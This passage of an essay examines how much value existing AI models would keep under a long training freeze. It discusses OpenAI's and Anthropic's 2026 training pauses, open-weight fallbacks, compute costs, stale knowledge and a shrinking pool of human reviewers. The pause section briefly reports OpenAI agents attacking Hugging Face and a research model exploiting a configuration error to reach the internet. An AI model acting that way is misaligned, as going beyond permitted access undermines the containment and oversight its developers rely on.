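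Researchers could learn more from companies that keep the same version of a model for several years. If those companies' results keep improving after the first few months, there is probably still a lot to gain from existing models. If their results level off while companies with newer models pull ahead, we would lose more from a long freeze.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their training in 2026, while their customers kept using existing models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed the growth of its models. For two weeks, it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. These measures followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and signs that Astra might have dangerous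 hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

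Anthropic slowed some of its work over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than one-off decisions by individual companies.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large dataset. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay was still in force in early December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in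 AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if security has not improved enough by January.

These pauses show that a company can stop training without switching off its products, because running a finished model doesn't require training a new one. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen in a freeze that lasted for years.

Customers would hardly notice an 11-day pause in pretraining, since new models normally come out months apart. Even a long stop in training would take time to affect them, because a developer may have finished models it has not yet released. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also recently suspended the general release of new frontier models. For its customers, this is closer to a freeze than the pretraining delay, because it affects them sooner.

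The pauses were also partial. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time, and other companies kept training models. He writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so customers who wanted a better model could soon get one from a competitor, which they could not do if every developer stopped.

Most importantly, everyone expected training to resume, so companies had no reason to reorganise their work around the models they had, or investors to give up on future ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether customers got more out of existing models during the pauses, and a few weeks would have been too short to find out.

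Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a lasting freeze. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. If such a limit stopped changing, it would amount to a freeze, but probably at a much higher level than today's models, and much more value would then remain than if models stopped improving now.

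### Keeping access to a frozen model

If AI models stopped improving, people could lose access to some of them. In the investor's scenario, the leading AI developers immediately lose 69 percent of their market value. They would save a great deal on training, which might make them profitable, but a developer that had borrowed heavily to build future models could still fail and shut down its service.

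A company can protect itself against losing access to a model by downloading an open-weight one. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable computers and staff can run a copy. The copy still works if the developer goes bankrupt or ends the contract. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June would not have affected such a copy, although a government could still make using it illegal.

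The downloaded model may be less capable than the best assistant. Suppose the claims handler scores 60 alone, 75 with the downloaded model and 80 with the best assistant. If she loses the best assistant and switches to the downloaded model, her score falls by 5 points instead of 20. If the insurer needs a score of 70, she is still as dependent on AI as before, but she no longer depends on one supplier.

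The gap between the best models and the downloadable ones may be fairly small. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and several Chinese developers publish their weights. A freeze could shrink the gap further if it let weaker developers train models as capable as the leaders'. If Fable or Astra became downloadable, as Guthmann assumes, the gap would close. But publishing the weights of the most capable models would also make their safeguards against misuse much easier to remove.

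### What cheaper computing could add

If existing models became cheaper to run, people could use them for more tasks. Suppose an insurer pays $2 to have an AI check a claim file, and each check prevents mistakes that would cost $1.50 on average. The insurer would lose money by checking every file. At 50 cents a file, it would save an average of $1 per file with the same model. Developers could lower their costs through the efficiency gains that Guthmann lists, and a freeze would also free up the computers they had been using for training. Prices could still rise if developers had been selling access at a loss to win customers.

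Cheaper computing also lets people run the same model many times. If a model solves a problem on 30 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A person or a computer also has to identify the correct attempt. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in Lean, and a good set of tests can do much of the checking for a program. For an insurance claim, a person may have to read all ten answers. Falling prices would therefore help most with tasks where answers are easy to check.

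### Outdated knowledge and the supply of checkers

A model learns about the world from data that end at a certain date, so more of what it learned becomes wrong as laws, products and software change. If 5 percent of the still-current facts an assistant relies on went out of date each year, 77 percent of the original facts would be current after five years and 60 percent after ten.

The insurer can partly solve this by giving the assistant the latest policy to read. That works well when a single clause changes, but less well when a new law alters how dozens of clauses fit together, because the model may keep applying the old pattern. Fine-tuning would help, but if a freeze banned even small amounts of further training, existing models would become steadily less useful for work that depends on recent information.

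The software around a model also needs maintenance. While OpenAI was testing its defences in September, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems, and The Straits Times lists Bun among the programs affected. Somebody has to install the repaired version even if the model has not changed.

Existing models would also lose value if fewer people could check their work, and firms may have little incentive to maintain that skill. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant decides 1,000 claims a week and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the mistakes let 25 through. If the experienced reviewers retire and their successors catch only a fifth, 40 get through. A better model that made about 31 mistakes would bring that number back down to about 25, even with the new reviewers. If models stopped improving,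 the insurer would need better software or better-trained reviewers to get the same result.

A freeze might make those reviewers easier to train. Developers now replace their models so often that what a reviewer learns about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next. If the insurer kept the same model for five years, its staff could collect examples of the model's mistakes and use them to teach newcomers. Employers would also have more reason to hire newcomers. A firm that expects next year's model to do a trainee's job may not train one, but if no better model is coming, it will need someone to replace the reviewers who retire.
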